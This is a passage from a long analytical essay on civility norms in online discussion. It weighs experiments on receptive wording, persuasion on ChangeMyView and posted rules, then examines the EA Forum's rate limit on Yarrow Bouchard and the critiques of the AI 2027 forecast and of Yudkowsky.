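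Even if an experiment finds that insults do harm, it doesn't show that moderators can reliably identify harmful comments. Experimenters can vary rudeness by adding "idiot" to half of the comments, but moderators have to judge real comments, and people disagree about which ones are uncivil. Lu and Tu cite earlier experiments in which people rated an uncivil comment as civil if it supported their own view. *Incivility Does Not Exist* (2025), an article in *The Journal of Politics*, goes further, treating incivility as dependent on people's perceptions.

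### Wording that sounds receptive

In *Conversational receptiveness*, Yeomans, Minson and colleagues (2020) studied wording that shows a willingness to engage thoughtfully with opposing views. They built an algorithm to detect it and applied it to policy discussions between government executives who disagreed. Executives who seemed receptive to their partners and scored as receptive on the algorithm were more popular as teammates, advisers and workplace representatives. The executives' ratings of their own receptiveness didn't predict this, so people who believe they are being open-minded may not come across that way.

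The same researchers found that Wikipedia editors who wrote more receptive posts received fewer personal attacks from editors who disagreed with them. This is a correlation, and receptive editors may also choose calmer disputes or have better reputations. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave writers a "receptiveness recipe". Readers were keener to work with these writers in future and found their messages more persuasive, which doesn't necessarily mean that the readers changed their minds.

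A follow-up, *Conversational receptiveness transmits between parties and bridges ideological conflict*, describes a new version of the algorithm, trained on people's ratings of messages from opponents. Phrases such as "I understand" and "you are right" raise a message's receptiveness score most, and hedges such as "maybe" raise it a little. Negations such as "never" and words such as "just" and "only" lower it. Words that introduce reasons, such as "because", lower it very slightly.

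Suppose Tom tells Mara, "The accounts do not show a cut, because the staff only moved to another department." The words "not", "because" and "only" would lower his receptiveness score, although this may be the most useful thing he could tell her. Adding "I understand why you were worried" could raise the score without weakening the correction. Receptive wording is therefore compatible with accuracy, but a high score is not evidence that a statement is accurate.

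People also disagree about which messages sound receptive. When different readers ranked the same two short messages, they agreed only 61% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The algorithm did about as well as the human readers. Some of the messages may have been very similar, but the result still counts against asking moderators to police the tone of individual comments.

### Whether tone is contagious

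The follow-up also tested something close to Sabien's claim that people answer in kind. The researchers taught some of 729 writers how to sound receptive, offered prizes for the most receptive messages, and had all of them respond to a political opponent. Another 2,328 people then read these responses and replied. Those who read a trained writer's message replied more receptively without any training themselves, though their wording changed only about a seventh as much as the trained writers' had. They also thought better of the writer and of other people with the writer's politics.

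This is good evidence that courtesy spreads, though weakly. It doesn't show that courtesy is a sign of good intentions, since the trained writers were following instructions and hoping for a prize. Someone arguing in bad faith could use the same phrases.

In an analysis of 119 pairs of government executives who exchanged messages over five rounds, the partners' receptiveness was uncorrelated at the start but became correlated as they talked. Partners who started less receptive rose by 0.14 on the researchers' scale, while those who started more receptive barely changed. The researchers concluded that the more receptive partner had more influence.

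Regression to the mean could also explain this result. A partner classed as less receptive from a single message may have written one that was unusually curt for them, and their later messages will probably look better whatever the other person does. Likewise, a partner whose first message was unusually warm will tend to look worse later. If everyone also became 0.08 more receptive as they settled in, and each partner moved 0.06 back towards their normal level, the curt partner would rise by 0.14 and the warm one by only 0.02, which matches the reported figures. The experiment with trained writers doesn't have this problem.

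The researchers also examined discussion boards for two online courses, a setting closer to LessWrong. Receptive posts tended to attract receptive comments from students who disagreed, but the association shrank by almost half after they accounted for the tone of the thread and each student's usual style.

Another reason for caution about this research is that Francesca Gino co-wrote the 2020 paper. According to Many Co-Authors, a project by six researchers who had worked with Gino, Harvard University requested the retraction of four of her articles in 2023 over concerns about data tampering. Gino has denied wrongdoing and sued the university. The concerns were about other papers, and the experiment with trained writers used newly recruited participants. But the follow-up also re-analysed the executives' conversations and trained its algorithm on data from the original project, so it isn't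 a fully independent check.

### What changes minds on ChangeMyView

ChangeMyView, a Reddit community, resembles LessWrong more than a newspaper's comment section does. Users post an opinion with their reasons, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their view. Moderators enforce rules about effort and engagement. In *Winning Arguments*, Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016) analysed about 20,600 ChangeMyView discussions from between 2013 and 2015. They matched replies that had earned a delta with replies to the same post that used similar vocabulary but hadn't earned one.

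The successful replies used calmer words, even when the researchers cut both replies to the same length. They also contained more links and more hedges, though the difference in hedges may be partly because successful replies were longer. The best predictor of success was how much a reply's vocabulary differed from the original post's, which may mean that the reply added new information or a new perspective.

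These features have limited predictive power. A model that compared each reply's vocabulary with the original post's picked the winner in 65% of new pairs, while choosing the longer reply was right about 60% of the time. In about 70% of the busier discussions, nobody earned a delta for changing the original poster's mind, even though the poster had asked for counterarguments.

Tan and colleagues don't claim that calm wording causes persuasion. Another possible explanation is that people with better arguments are also calmer. ChangeMyView's rules probably keep the worst abuse out of the data, so the study is better evidence about intense and moderate language than about insults and courtesy. A delta shows that someone changed their mind, possibly from a true belief to a false one.

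The study also found that challengers had almost no chance of a delta after five rounds of argument with the original poster. People who are going to be persuaded often concede early, so the arguments that continue tend to be the hardest cases, and their low success rate doesn't show that long arguments are useless. Long arguments may also help readers, whose opinions the study didn't measure.

### An AI assistant for arguments about guns

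Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, tested politer wording in live conversations. In October 2022 they paired up 1,574 Americans who disagreed about gun regulation and had them chat online. In randomly chosen pairs, one person received suggestions from GPT-3, an early language model made by OpenAI. Before some of their messages went out, the model offered three alternatives, each using a different technique:

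- *restatement*, or repeating the other person's main point to show understanding
- *validation*, or acknowledging that it is legitimate to hold a different view
- *politeness*, or making the same statement more courteously

Participants could send one of the assistant's suggestions, edit it, or keep their original message. They accepted about two-thirds of the suggestions. The assistant improved people's ratings of the conversation and made them more willing to respect opponents' views, particularly when their partner was using it. It didn't change their opinions about gun policy. The researchers had predicted this because they had designed the assistant to improve conversations without persuading anyone.

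The Decoder's *Respect instead of sarcasm* describes a more recent study with similar results. Better arguments and a more respectful tone improved political debates and made people more open to other perspectives, but rarely changed their opinions. This is less favourable to civility than the results from ChangeMyView, perhaps because ChangeMyView's users have volunteered to be persuaded, while participants in these studies had not.

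Argyle and colleagues also sorted the messages into topics, such as background checks and school safety, and found no significant difference in topic between the original and reworded versions. This only partly answers the worry that politeness removes content. When Davis changed Hoffman's "hoarding money" to "accumulating funds", the topic stayed the same but an accusation disappeared. The assistant's rewordings also contained more hedges than the originals. If Tom is 95% sure of something and the assistant adds "perhaps", his message becomes gentler but gives Mara a worse idea of how confident he is.

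Another limitation is that only 44% of participants were in chats that lasted the planned length. To estimate the effect of longer use, the researchers had to assume that the suggestions didn't influence who kept talking. If the suggestions did, the people who stayed in the two groups may not have been comparable.

### Steelmanning is almost untested

The gun experiment can't show whether restating an opponent's view is useful on its own, because the assistant offered restatement alongside the other two techniques and participants chose among them. People who chose to restate may have differed from those who chose politeness, or may have been at an easier point in the conversation. About 30% of the accepted suggestions were restatements, but how much they contributed to the benefit is unknown.

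Researchers have hardly tested steelmanning. In their work on the Ideological Turing Test, which is closer to restatement than to steelmanning, Brand and colleagues measured how well people could describe opposing views, but not whether doing so improves a discussion. To compare the techniques, researchers could randomly assign people to answer an argument as stated, restate it accurately before answering, or answer a stronger version of it, and then test how well both sides understood the issue. For now, the case for or against steelmanning rests on examples and the experience of people like Yudkowsky, Karnofsky and Davis.

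In the ChangeMyView data, successful replies took a smaller proportion of their content words from the original post than unsuccessful replies did, so repeating a poster's argument in the poster's own words probably isn't enough to persuade them. This is only weak evidence about steelmanning, because a good restatement may use different words and the study didn't identify restatements or steelmen.

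### Who keeps taking part

Most experiments on comments study bystanders, but moderators also worry about authors. In an experiment described in *The Impact of Giving Feedback in Online Discussions*, disapproving replies upset the original commenters and made them less willing to continue. The researchers traced this to a feeling of losing face. The result supports the moderators' belief that bad experiences put authors off, but it also suggests that rudeness is only part of the problem. Polite criticism also expresses disapproval, so a forum can't protect authors from disapproval without giving up criticism.

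*Incivility makes me angrier than uncivil disagreement* (Rosenberg, 2025), a survey experiment with news comments, found that incivility made even bystanders angrier and more anxious, whether or not it came with disagreement.

The strongest evidence that stated rules affect participation comes from Reddit's science community, which had about 13 million subscribers. In *Preventing harassment and increasing group participation through social norms in 2,190 online science discussions* (2019), J. Nathan Matias displayed the community's rules at the top of randomly chosen discussions. Newcomers in those discussions were over 8 percentage points more likely to follow the rules, and their participation rose by 70% on average.

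Moderators may still have more work. Suppose that without the notice, 100 newcomers comment and 30% of them break a rule. With the notice, 170 comment and 22% break a rule, so the number of offenders rises from 30 to about 37. The discussion improves because a larger share of comments is acceptable, but a small staff may struggle to keep up.

Matias's experiment is relevant to Ruby's doubts about an official list of norms for LessWrong. Ruby feared that people would argue like lawyers about whether someone had broken a rule. Mostly regular users would do this, whereas Matias studied newcomers. He also tested whether displaying rules helps in a community that already enforces them, so the experiment can't show how much enforcement contributes. It also can't show whether rules keep experienced contributors from leaving.

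Moderators can also reduce rudeness without deleting anything. *Resolving the Ethical Tension Between Creating a Civil Environment and Facilitating Free Expression Online* found that placing uncivil comments in the middle of a list made later users less likely to post uncivil comments. The study didn't test whether this changed anyone's attitudes. Reordering comments would also be hard within a long argument, where each comment answers the one before.

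### Assuming good faith on Wikipedia

Wikipedia has the best-known rule about good faith. In the 2024 commentary *Assuming Good Faith Online*, Goldman explains that editors should assume others aren't deliberately trying to hurt Wikipedia, even when their actions are harmful. This requires less than Sabien does, because editors only have to act as though a person isn't a vandal, not as though that person is looking for the truth.

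Editors needn't keep assuming good faith when there is "obvious evidence to the contrary", an exception that Sabien also makes. The rule also can't apply to the automated programs that help moderate the site, because they don't form beliefs about people's motives. In addition, experienced editors tend to be suspicious of newcomers who have done nothing wrong, although another Wikipedia page asks them to be welcoming. This suspicion is the most worrying exception, because newcomers make innocent mistakes and haven't had time to earn a reputation.

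Goldman thinks large services can no longer rely on users' good faith. Early Internet users were fewer, more alike and more likely to meet again, so they had reason to protect their reputations. Large services now attract spammers, criminals and state-sponsored attackers. When the *Los Angeles Times* let readers edit one of its pages, vandals overran the feature and the newspaper closed it within 48 hours.

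If Goldman is right, presuming good faith should work better on LessWrong and the EA Forum than on Wikipedia, because regular users know each other. It should also become harder as a forum grows, which may be partly why LessWrong began checking every newcomer's first contributions in 2023. But Goldman relies on history and examples, and doesn't measure how the rule affects behaviour. Yeomans and colleagues' study of Wikipedia editors doesn't test this either, because all the editors it compares were subject to the rule.

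### Accuracy and the step to small forums

Sorting the main studies by outcome shows where evidence is missing. A dash means the study didn't report that kind of result.

| Study | Politeness | Willingness to continue | Change of opinion | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues | – | – | Rude comments widened differences | – |
| Yeomans and colleagues | Receptive editors received fewer attacks | Readers preferred receptive writers as future partners | Messages *seemed* more persuasive | – |
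| Tan and colleagues | – | – | Calmer replies succeeded more often | – |
| Argyle and colleagues | Rewording made messages politer | – | None | – |
| Matias | Newcomers followed the rules more often | More newcomers commented | – | – |

The research that comes closest to measuring accuracy is about personality. *Why Won't You Listen to Me?* introduced an 18-item questionnaire that measures how receptive people are to opposing views. People with high scores judged arguments for and against their own position more impartially, and reported less mind wandering during a speech they disagreed with. Impartial judgement should help people reach accurate beliefs, but these findings don't show that a forum can make users more impartial by asking them to be receptive. The questionnaire may only identify people who are already fair-minded.

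The results may also not apply to LessWrong or the EA Forum. *Understanding news-related user comments and their effects* (Kubin, Merz and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 248 studies and found that the research concentrates on online news articles. People who comment on news stories are often strangers who will never meet again. Regular users of a small forum know who is usually blunt and who is usually careful, so they may pay less attention to a rude phrase. Many have also chosen a place where people argue, and those who can't stand it may have left.

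Newcomers to AI risk, by contrast, are in much the same position as the people who read about nanosilver, and may be just as likely to use an insult as a shortcut to an opinion. If so, a rude argument between two experts could harm silent readers more than it harms either expert. Moderators' decisions also affect these readers, who rarely appear in disputes about norms.

The studies also tested a narrower range of bad behaviour than the forums argue about. Calling someone an idiot is easy to recognise and already against the EA Forum's rules. None of the experiments tested the cases that most worry Habryka, which are a polite critic who asks dozens of questions and a sneer that never states an objection. The finding that disapproval discourages authors is relevant to these cases, but it can't show whether the authors' work would have been better or worse without the criticism.

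Researchers could test the claim about accuracy more directly on LessWrong, because many of its users are used to putting probabilities on their beliefs. Volunteers could estimate the answers to factual questions, read objections to their reasoning, and estimate again. Half would see the objections in plain language, and half would see them with insults added. The researchers could compare how much each group's accuracy improved. They would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. That is a lot for a small forum, though asking each person many questions would reduce the number.

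## Whether the rules fall harder on critics

Users who challenge popular views on the two forums often suspect that moderators and voters are stricter with them than with others. The best-documented recent case is Yarrow Bouchard's. She doubts that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive soon, while many of the EA Forum's most active users expect it within years. AGI means AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. Since January 2026, Bouchard has been limited indefinitely to two comments a week. She later argued publicly about the reasons with Toby Tremlett, who runs the Forum at the Centre for Effective Altruism and helps moderate it.

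### From an automatic limit to a moderator's decision

In December 2025 Bouchard complained on her page of short posts, *Yarrow's Quick takes* (Bouchard, 2023), that the EA Forum's software had limited her to one comment a day because readers had downvoted her recent comments. The limit would last until her new comments had earned 25 net karma. She had more than 1,000 karma at the time, and all 24 of her posts had positive scores. She thought people were downvoting opinions they disliked. One of her comments with a negative score had pointed out a flaw in a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which later corrected its report.

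A user called Jason replied that anonymous voters had in effect suspended an established user. The voters didn't have to give reasons, and nobody could tell whether they included her opponents in the argument. A few people voting on one thread had also limited how much she could post across the whole Forum, on any subject. Jason wanted a low score to prompt a moderator's review instead of an automatic penalty.

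A moderator's decision was no gentler. In private messages in December and January, Tremlett told Bouchard that the moderators were temporarily limiting her comments, and then that the limit would stay. Bouchard says the limit was two comments a week, which Tremlett didn't dispute. He calls it a rate limit, while she calls it a "soft ban" and says he warned her that a full ban might follow.

She seems to have been able to post more than the limit suggests. On 6 and 7 June 2026 she posted five replies under her own short posts, and her *Invitation for bets* shows that she was still active at the end of October. Either the moderators had relaxed the limit or it didn't cover her own page. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *What's with all the bans recently* preferred rate limits to bans because limited users can still complain and take part in discussions of their own posts. But someone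 who can post freely only on her own page can't easily answer claims made elsewhere.

### Tremlett's account

Tremlett rejected nearly all of Bouchard's account of the decision. He wrote that the moderators objected to how she disagreed, mainly her repeated sneering and snark, and did not want to stop her from disagreeing. He also described her disagreements as unproductive and tiring, usually because she read people too literally or became too defensive.

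He added that the problem grew with the amount she wrote. If he remembered correctly, she had once written almost a fifth of all the words on the Forum in a week. He said her long comments were full of misunderstandings that took others a lot of work to clear up, though writing a lot was not an offence in itself. He cited Habryka's idea of asymmetric effort and said she could be a valuable contributor "in small doses".

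Tremlett said the moderators had not taken the decision lightly and had written several internal documents about it. He had told Bouchard that critical voices like hers were crucial to the Forum and that she could be particularly valuable if she changed her approach a little. He stressed that this was his own view and that other moderators might see it differently.

### Bouchard's account

Bouchard says the reason for the limit changed. In her account, the first message mentioned snark. She asked for examples, and Tremlett replied that he didn't have time to find any. She told him she was taking the criticism seriously and had written three drafts of one comment to soften its tone. The third message made the limit indefinite and gave the explanation about unproductive disagreements, literal readings and defensiveness. She counted 971 words in the three messages. Nobody had told her she wrote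 too much until Tremlett mentioned it in public.

Tremlett answered that "difficult-to-dispel misunderstandings" was part of what he had meant by unproductive disagreements. That is possible, since a moderator can have more than one reason, but Bouchard could hardly have guessed from his message that she should write fewer words. Under their handbook, moderators should be able to explain a decision, and they explained this one late and without examples. Tremlett said that he had tried to be specific, that snark was easier to explain than the broader problem, and that a full account might need a post as long as Habryka's on Achmiz.

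Bouchard also complains that people who were rude to her faced no visible penalty. She says users called her or her comments stupid and accused her of bad faith, and several used the Forum's "made me laugh" reaction to mock her. She reported many comments. By her account, the moderators removed none and replied publicly to only one. She says she stayed polite throughout, never used the laugh reaction to mock anyone and never accused anyone of bad faith.

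Tremlett replied that using the reaction for mockery does break the norms and that, as far as he knew, moderators had at least messaged the offender in almost every case. He usually writes to offenders privately, because a public reprimand would be too embarrassing for a small offence. He also said that a few borderline comments would always remain on the site for "someone motivated to find them". Bouchard answered that she hadn't gone looking for insults, since people had addressed them to her.

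She wants moderators to delete insults, or edit them out of otherwise acceptable comments, and says she would ban anyone who repeatedly sneered. In June 2025 she had announced an indefinite break from the Forum because a few nasty users had spoiled it for her. She and Tremlett therefore agree that the Forum should have civility rules, but disagree about what counts as a breach and whether the moderators apply the rules evenly.

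### What her public comments show

Some of Bouchard's writing is public and gives some support to both accounts, though readers can't know which comments the moderators had in mind. She often thanks people for corrections and says when a question is open. But in May 2025 she wrote that rationalists "piss me off" and that Yudkowsky "exhales contempt". A moderator could reasonably object to that tone, although Tremlett didn't mention those remarks.

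An exchange from December 2025 comes closer to the pattern he described. Thomas Kwa, another user, suggested that people downvote some opinions partly because they see the writer as part of an "outgroup". When Bouchard asked what he meant, he posted a list from the AI model Claude of groups whose opinions would probably attract downvotes. It included philosophers who reject utilitarianism as fundamentally misguided. Bouchard objected that the philosopher Will MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, is only 50% confident in consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. She also called shutting out an outgroup "morally, subculturally, and epistemically bankrupt". Kwa replied that she was blaming him for a habit he had described but not recommended, and that she had misread the list. He then left the conversation.

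Kwa was right about the list, since being unsure about a theory is different from thinking it fundamentally misguided. But Bouchard had a good reason to ask what a vague word meant, and her criticism of the habit was fair. The exchange makes Tremlett's description more believable but doesn't show that it justified a limit. Seven months earlier, Bouchard had herself advised users to let minor details go because correcting them leads to long, unimportant debates.

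An even-handed moderator would treat mistaken critics and mistaken supporters alike, so the question of fairness doesn't depend on whether she is right about AGI.

### How other users saw it

Most people who commented on the limit thought it was a mistake or wanted a better explanation. David Mathers had often argued with Bouchard. He found arguing with her stressful and thought her a bit reluctant to concede, but he still opposed the limit because her comments were usually substantive and people could ignore them. He credited her with noticing important things others had missed, including a problem in a study he had cited.

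Another user thought the comparison with Achmiz was backwards. Habryka had complained about very short questions that took authors a long time to answer, whereas Bouchard wrote long comments and stated her own position openly. Voters may hesitate to downvote an innocent-looking question, but they had already downvoted many of Bouchard's comments, so others should have felt less pressure to respond. The user believed that Bouchard's opponents had often behaved worse than she had, and that her criticism of popular ideas was an important reason she was treated differently.

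A long comment can also take more work to answer than to write, so the comparison isn't quite backwards. Ten doubtful claims made in 500 words may take 2,000 words to answer. But the user is right that this problem differs from Achmiz's and that votes deal with it better.

On the other side, one occasional contributor thanked the moderators. This person often stayed out of discussions because they had too little spare time to deal with posts and comments like those in the thread. They said they were speaking up in case the replies came mostly from people with the opposite view. That concern is reasonable, since people who avoid long arguments will also tend to avoid one about moderation. The comments therefore can't show what most users wanted.

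Testimony from moderated users is also weak evidence. In *Has anyone else noticed that the EA Forum moderation is quite intense* (2021), the Forum's lead moderator at the time reported that the most common reaction to a warning was to understand it but deny having done anything wrong. Both fairly and unfairly treated users would say that. Similarly, when a newcomer concluded from downvotes that dissent was unwelcome, another user replied that every intellectual community ignores some ideas as too misguided to discuss, and that people who hold those ideas will think the community dogmatic whether or not it is.

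### How an even rule can weigh more on a dissenter

Moderators could treat everyone alike and still burden critics more. Suppose Mara posts an unpopular argument and ten people each reply with 200 words. If she answers each reply at the same length, she writes half the words in the discussion, and each of the others writes 5%. She also has ten times as many chances to lose her temper as any of them. If moderators look at who writes the most or who is in the most disputes, they will notice Mara first. This may explain part of Bouchard's large share of the Forum's words, though Bouchard also chose to write long comments.

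Votes can add to the burden. Kwa thought that Bouchard's critics often objected to her reasoning and not only to her conclusions. Bouchard replied that on a controversial subject people disagree about which reasoning is good, so downvoting what looks like bad reasoning will usually mean downvoting the other side. Both are probably right. Tremlett cited Bouchard's negative scores in support of his view, but the people who downvoted her may have disliked her opinions as much as her manners.

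The complaint about misunderstandings is more open to bias than the complaint about snark. A moderator can recognise "you're stupider than a potted plant", Bouchard's own example of an insult, without knowing anything about AI. But to decide that someone has misunderstood an argument, the moderator has to decide who is right about it. A moderator who expects AGI soon may sincerely see persistence as confusion when it comes from a sceptic and as patience when it comes from a supporter. The Forum's stated policy on criticism avoids this problem because it allows bad criticism that is civil. The moderators would have stayed closer to that policy if they had acted on the snark alone and shown Bouchard examples.

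Moderators also openly take a user's record into account. In one decision in *Moderator Comments* (Addison, Cheng and colleagues), Addison publicly warned a user for a comment that he would normally have handled with a private message. He explained that the team has less tolerance for people who "have not yet shown that they can engage productively". This is understandable, since a new account is more likely to belong to a troll. But outside critics are also more likely to be new, so the policy will tend to be harder on them even if moderators don't judge users by their opinions.

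In 2021, when a comment that had drawn a warning turned out to have 143 karma, some users suggested taking its popularity into account. The lead moderator refused, because he associated giving valued users more leeway with bad results in many other settings. The comment's author, Halstead, had made negative claims about other people. The moderator accepted that the claims were broadly correct but objected to how Halstead had presented them. On the same day, the moderators publicly banned Émile Torres (then writing as Phil Torres), who has become one of the movement's best-known critics, for one year. Halstead received only a warning, but at least in his case popularity didn't protect a user from being reprimanded.

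### A fair comparison

Counting the warnings that each side receives wouldn't settle the matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that moderators warn the authors of exactly half of all rude comments, whoever wrote them:

| | Critics of popular views | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | 200 | 800 |
| Rude comments | 20 | 20 |
| Warnings | 10 | 10 |
| Warnings per 100 comments | 5 | 1.25 |
| Share of rude comments that led to a warning | 50% | 50% |

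Critics receive four times as many warnings per comment, but the moderators have treated both sides identically. Moderators could also be biased even if warning rates were equal. If critics were half as rude as supporters and moderators were twice as strict with them, both groups would receive warnings at the same rate.

A better test would compare equally rude comments. Researchers could sample comments from both sides, remove the names and scores, and ask people with varied opinions about AI to rate how uncivil each one is. They could then check whether moderators had acted more often against critics at the same level of rudeness. They should also include the comment that each person was replying to, because a rude reply to an insult is more excusable than unprovoked rudeness.

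Even with names removed, a comment about AGI usually reveals which side its author is on. Lu and Tu cite experiments in which people were more likely to see an uncivil comment as civil if they agreed with it. So researchers could also write pairs of equally dismissive comments that differ only in their conclusion, such as "Nobody who uses these models for real work could think AGI is near" and the same sentence ending "is far off". If moderators who saw only one version of each pair objected more often to the sceptical ones, the difference would have to come from the opinion.

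This experiment would be more practical than waiting for enough real cases. Suppose moderators issue warnings for 30% of critics' rude comments and 15% of supporters'. A study would need about 120 rude comments from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and those comments would lead to 54 warnings. In 2021 the lead moderator reported about one warning a month, roughly half of them for rudeness, so the Forum would take about nine years to issue 54 warnings for rudeness. Moderators may well be busier now, since Tremlett describes enforcing civility as a major part of their work.

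Votes would be easier to study. Both forums count agreement separately from karma, and Kwa suggested checking how closely the two scores are correlated on each site. If comments that people disagree with lose much more karma on one forum than on the other, that forum's automatic limits probably restrict dissenters more. This wouldn't prove bias, because people may disagree with some comments because they are badly argued.

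### Why outsiders can't check

Neither forum appears to have published a comparison of how its moderators treat critics and other users. The closest thing is a 2021 count by the EA Forum's lead moderator, covering about two and a half years. He listed two temporary bans, nine public interventions from the most recent year, and 26 private messages, seven of them about rude or insulting language. The Forum averaged about 40 comments a day, so one warning a month meant about one for every 1,200 comments. He had received roughly equal numbers of complaints that the moderators tolerated too much rudeness and that they policed tone too much. None of this shows whether the people they warned were critics, or how many equally rude comments they left alone.

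The individual decisions in *Moderator Comments* don't settle the question either. Cheng banned a user for three months for repeated rudeness after an earlier warning. Will Aldred announced a six-month ban for trolling on a user who had mostly attacked what they saw as groupthink among effective altruists. Aldred admitted he was slightly worried: "I hope I'm not making the Forum more like an echo chamber." To judge whether critics are treated more harshly, readers would also need to see how moderators treat equally provocative defenders of the movement.

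One case can't show bias, and the private warnings make this one especially hard to judge. Whether Tremlett wrote to every user who mocked Bouchard or to none of them, she would see their reactions still in place and no public rebuke. Tremlett and Bouchard could therefore both be describing their experience accurately. Private messages also don't give the targets of rudeness the visible response that the moderators' handbook recommends.

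By contrast, Habryka's long public explanation of the Achmiz ban included claims that Davis could check. Nobody can check the grounds for Bouchard's limit without knowing which comments the moderators relied on. Tremlett acknowledged that it was unfair to leave her to explain the limit to other users. He said he would ask his colleagues about bringing back public explanations and would give more detail about her case if they agreed. A colleague then wrote in the thread that Tremlett was away and that the other moderators had no capacity to reply. When Tremlett returned in the autumn after two months' leave, he wrote that the Forum's staff was down to one developer and himself.

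He had also suggested a live log showing when a moderator had messaged a user, without naming the user. The log would be more useful if each entry quoted the offending words and cited the rule they broke. Bouchard could then see whether a mocking reaction had led to a warning, the warned user would avoid most of the embarrassment, and researchers would have part of the record they need. The moderators could also ask colleagues who took no part in a decision to review it, as they did when three of them replaced another user's ban with a rate limit.

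## Whether the norms keep hostile outside critics productive

Bouchard at least wanted to keep writing for the EA Forum. Critics from outside the community have less reason to stay, and some arrive angry. One argument for civility and charity is that replying this way to scornful critics draws out usable criticism that a hostile reply would lose.

Suppose Mara writes that Tom's safety report is "a joke". If Tom asks which part she means, she may tell him that a table on page nine counts the same staff twice. If he tells her to learn to read, she will probably leave without mentioning the table.

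People on the forums seem to assume that the norms keep hostile critics productive more often than they argue for it. Sabien came close to arguing for it when he wrote that a patient reply may persuade some hostile people to cooperate. A skeptic described the assumption more directly in a comment on Mowshowitz's *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation* (2023). The conversation was between Yudkowsky and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who dismisses the idea that AI threatens human survival. The commenter had seen LessWrong users suggest that the community should take care "not to alienate people like LeCun" with blunt disagreement, but weakly held the opposite view. To the commenter, LeCun seemed to be making little effort because he looked down on his opponents, and he might think harder if they gained political influence. Another user replied that LeCun might only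 find cleverer ways not to change his mind.

### titotal and the AI 2027 forecast

*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes AI becoming superintelligent in 2027. The group supported it with a model of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that does a human researcher's coding work 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. In June 2025, a computational physicist attacked that model in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025), calling it "pretty bad" and objecting to people treating "shoddy toy models as rigorous research".

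titotal mainly criticized the curve the model uses for AI's *time horizon*, the length of the tasks it can reliably complete, measured by how long they take a person. In one version, the horizon starts at 15 minutes and doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The doublings therefore take 4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … months, which adds up to 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months. The horizon thus becomes infinite in less than four years, and titotal pointed out that this would be true even if it had started at a nanosecond. The forecasters gave curves of this kind about a 40% probability, and he thought they had given little justification for them.

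Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, two of the authors, thanked titotal and paid him $500 under their existing rewards programme for finding errors. They agreed that a graph they had publicised did not represent the model's typical path to a superhuman coder in 2027. They dropped an argument that he had shown supported the opposite conclusion, and promised to explain that their "exponential" curve grew faster than exponentially once AI began to speed up research. But they still thought the disputed curve was plausible, and they defended adjusting the numbers by judgement where data were lacking. They first wrote that the critique would not significantly move their median forecast, but Lifland later added that the resulting changes plausibly would.

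The critic, titotal, also stayed in the discussion. In the comments on *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, he thanked AI 2027's authors for "engaging in good faith" and raised a new objection. Late in the curve, an AI would take about five weeks to progress from tasks that require a thousand years of human work to tasks that require ten thousand, and he couldn't see what would cause such a jump. He also withdrew his accusation that the authors had left a parameter out of their write-up, since it was in a table he had overlooked, and apologised for calling the omission a falsehood.

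This looks like a success for courtesy, though titotal was not a very hostile critic or much of an outsider. He describes himself as "a physicist, not a Rationalist", but *The Practical Value of Flawed Models*, a friendly reply on the EA Forum, came from someone who was already a fan of his work. Before his article appeared, he had corresponded with the forecasters for weeks, and Lifland had checked it for factual errors. In the article he calls them "generally helpful and kind". Courtesy may well have helped during those private exchanges, since Lifland agreed to some of the changes then. But most of the usable criticism was already in the published article, so it would have been available even if the replies had been rude.

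The comments are better evidence. One user, writing "not-very-charitably" by their own description, said that the technical details looked like free parameters tuned to fit the authors' intuitions and that the marketing was somewhat misleading. Lifland asked which parts of the marketing they meant. The user answered that the authors had pointed to their large volume of research as if the forecasts followed directly from it, when the research had only informed the forecasts. The user also apologised for exaggerating another point. Lifland thought he perhaps should have included a disclaimer.

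Someone else called the publicised graph deceptive. Lifland listed what he could remember of how he and his colleagues had produced it, including that he had run out of time to plot a real run of the model. The accuser thanked him and asked why they had made a special simplification at all, and Kokotajlo agreed that they should have used the real model. In both exchanges, a patient answer turned an accusation into a complaint the authors could act on. However, the first user wrote about what "we" care about on LessWrong, which isn't how an outsider talks.

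It is harder to say how much the criticism improved the forecast. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released that December, puts the median date for a superhuman coder about five years later than the comparable earlier model, on Lifland's estimates. About two of those years come from assuming that AI has a smaller effect on research before that date. The forecasters had neglected diminishing returns, and they found a bug in how the old model filled in the years between the present and the superhuman coder. titotal had criticised the same part of the model. He ran it backwards and found that it made current progress 66% faster than in 2022, although one of the forecasters thought AI tools had sped up part of the research by only 3% to 30%. His result pointed to a problem there, but he explained it differently from the forecasters. The other three years come from updated estimates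 and new assumptions about computing power and staff.

Even readers who welcomed titotal's critique spent time on its tone. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Mowshowitz was "very much thankful for the substance" but complained about the word "bad" in the title, arguing that readers would have known titotal disagreed without it.

### A "hit piece" on Yudkowsky

In August 2023, omnizoid, an undergraduate and former fan of Yudkowsky, published a much more scornful post, *Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Frequently, Confidently, Egregiously Wrong* (2023). He called it a "hit piece" and wrote that Yudkowsky had "swindled many of the smartest people into believing" implausible things. He later decided that the tone was "not ideal" and changed much of it, so the current version is milder than the original. He wanted readers to stop deferring to Yudkowsky, and his main examples were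 Yudkowsky's views on consciousness, decision theory and animals.

The first example is easy to check. Philosophers use "zombie" for an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person but has no conscious experience. Some argue that if such a being is possible, consciousness must be something more than physics. Yudkowsky had written that the standard term for this position is "epiphenomenalism", the view that consciousness has no effect on the physical world. But people who accept the argument can also hold that consciousness affects the world. The encyclopedia entry that Yudkowsky cited says so, and David Chalmers, probably the best-known defender of the argument, had said so in a polite comment under Yudkowsky's original essay.

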